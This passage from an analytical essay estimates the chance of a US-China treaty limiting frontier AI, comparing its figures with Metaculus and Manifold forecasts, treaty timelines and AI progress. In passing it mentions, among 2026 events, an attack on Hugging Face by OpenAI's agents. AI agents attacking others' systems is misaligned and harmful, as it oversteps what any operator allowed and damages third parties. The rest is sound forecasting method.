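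### Comparison with published forecasts

Since March 2024, Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, has asked the similar question of whether the United States and China will be party to any AI regulation treaty "that controls or monitors AI development". In November 2025, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) gave this a 17% chance by 2030, 26% by 2035 and 36% by 2040, down from 19%, 30% and 40% that July.

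The 26% is more than twice the central estimate here, but it includes treaties that would monitor AI development without limiting it. If half of the qualifying treaties only monitored, the comparable figure would be 13%. That half is a guess, but monitoring is probably easier to agree on than a cap.

The forecasts for signature help explain the rest of the gap. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 40% chance that both countries would sign such a treaty by 2035 and a 25% chance that they would be party to one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a treaty signed by then about a 62% chance of being in force, and the 2030 figures, 26% and 16%, give the same result. That is close to the 60% in the direct count of past agreements and a little above the 49% used here. Most of the disagreement is about signature, which has a 40% chance in the Metaculus forecast and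 a 20% chance in the central case.

The signature forecast is the less reliable of the two. Only 19 people had made predictions by January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. Metaculus' estimated chance of signature by 2035 also fell by 18 points in eight months, from 58% in December 2024.

All these forecasts predate the events of 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the start of the dialogue between the United States and China. In June 2026, Metaculus put the chance of a narrower outcome, an agreement between the two countries before 2029 to limit frontier AI development, at 9%. In the central case, talks have a 20% chance of beginning before 2029 and, if they begin, a 40% chance of succeeding. That gives 8%, although some of those treaties would be signed after 2028.

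A thinly traded market on Manifold, where people bet play money, gave a higher estimate. In March 2026, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23% chance of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work. A moratorium is a stricter limit than many treaties would impose, but the market doesn't require a treaty. Coordinated national policies could count, as could a US-led coalition that excluded China and threatened to enforce the limit against it. The 23% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a treaty with China.

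For comparison, in July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in such an organisation. The organisation would not have to include China or limit anyone.

A forecast that matches an estimate supports it only if the two are independent. Someone who multiplied Metaculus's 40% chance of signature by 60% to get 24% could not cite the site's 26% forecast as confirmation.

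### Treaty delays and the pace of AI

Even a quick treaty might take effect late. Suppose formal talks opened in January 2027, though neither government has announced any. If the talks took 20 months, like those on conventional forces in Europe, and ratification took ten months, as for New START, the treaty would enter into force in July 2029. If the talks took 32 months, like the test ban talks, and the treaty then took 20 months to enter into force, the median for universal treaties, the date would be May 2031.

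In June 2026, about 1,700 forecasters on Metaculus gave June 2028 as their median date for the first "weakly general" AI system, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. If the median is right, such a system would exist a year before the faster treaty took effect. A fixed limit on computing power would also be out of date by then. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI estimates, a limit proposed in January 2027 would by July 2029 allow systems that would have needed 16 times as much computing power when the limit was proposed. By May 2031, it would allow systems that would have needed more than 100 times as much.

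The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a good precedent for people who expect an AI crisis to shorten these delays. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it and brought it into force within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The slowdown josefely describes also begins after a "warning shot", an AI incident serious enough to frighten governments. Metaculus lists AI disasters that force countries to cooperate among the main factors that could raise the odds of a new safety organisation.

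After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union settled for the part of a nuclear test ban that needed no inspections. A frontier AI treaty would probably need inspections, so the 1963 test ban is a weaker precedent for it.

A crisis can also set governments against each other, as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan did while SALT II was before the Senate. An AI disaster that American officials blamed on a Chinese company could end an AI treaty's chances in the same way. A crisis is most likely to help a treaty if both governments blame the technology and a short draft is already available.

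The earlier example, with a 25% chance of a crisis, can represent both views. It assumes that a crisis raises the chance of signature from 10% to 50%. If a crisis raised it only to 20%, the chance of adoption would fall from 10% to 5%. If the chance of a crisis were 50%, with the other figures unchanged, the chance of adoption would be about 17%. Much of the disagreement about AI treaties may be about how likely a crisis is and how much it would raise the chance of signature.

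### Using the result

The adoption figure goes into the formula for expected risk reduction. With the same invented figures for compliance (0.7) and effectiveness (0.4) as before,

0.097 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.027

so the treaty would remove about 2.7% of the risk on average. The low and high cases give 0.4% and 9.7%. These are shares of the risk. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 10%, a 2.7% reduction would lower it to about 9.7%.

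The central case also leaves about a 10% chance that both countries sign a treaty by 2031 but it is not in force by the deadline. If the two governments observed a third of such treaties, and each one observed removed 20% of the risk, this would add 0.7 percentage points to the expected reduction in risk. The estimate uses a third, well below the 71% that the arms control record suggests, because the unratified limits that states observed were mostly easy to meet.

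Delay also reduces effectiveness. If half of the risk falls before the treaty enters into force, the treaty can only reduce the other half. Its effectiveness against the total risk then drops from 0.4 to 0.2, and the expected reduction falls to about 1.4%. Someone who believes that the most dangerous systems will arrive before 2030 should give very little weight to a treaty that takes effect in 2034, however likely it is to do so.

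The terms also depend on each other. Negotiators could make a treaty easier to adopt by removing inspections and loosening the limit. Suppose this raised adoption to 25% but cut effectiveness to 0.1, with compliance at 0.8 because the treaty requires less. The expected reduction would be 2.0%, which is smaller than the stricter treaty's, even though the weaker treaty would be more than twice as likely to take effect.

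### Checking someone else's estimate

- The estimate should name the states, the kind of instrument and the date. "An AI treaty by 2035" could refer to the Council of Europe's convention, which doesn't restrict frontier AI development.
- A base rate should start where the proposal is now. For a treaty that nobody is negotiating, a rate that starts from signature leaves out the two most uncertain steps.
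- Each factor should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. A low figure for Senate approval often describes today's Senate voting on a treaty that no president has signed.
- The product of the steps after signature should be close to the direct count of 60% within three years, or the forecaster should explain the difference.
- The same objection should not reduce several factors by its full amount. Commercial opposition, for example, could easily lower the chances of talks, signature and Senate approval at once.
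- The forecaster should say which states must ratify. If the text doesn't exist yet, the estimate needs a guess about the clause, and the least willing required state sets a ceiling on the answer.
- A treaty needs time after signature. A chance of signature by 2035 and a chance of entry into force by 2035 do not belong in the same multiplication unless the second allows for late signatures.
- Informal commitments should count throughout or not at all. Compliance figures also need to match, so that cheating and withdrawal reduce the result only once.
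- The estimate should show which inputs are guesses and what happens when they change. If one guess can triple the answer, as the chance that talks begin can here, a single percentage without a range claims more than the evidence supports.
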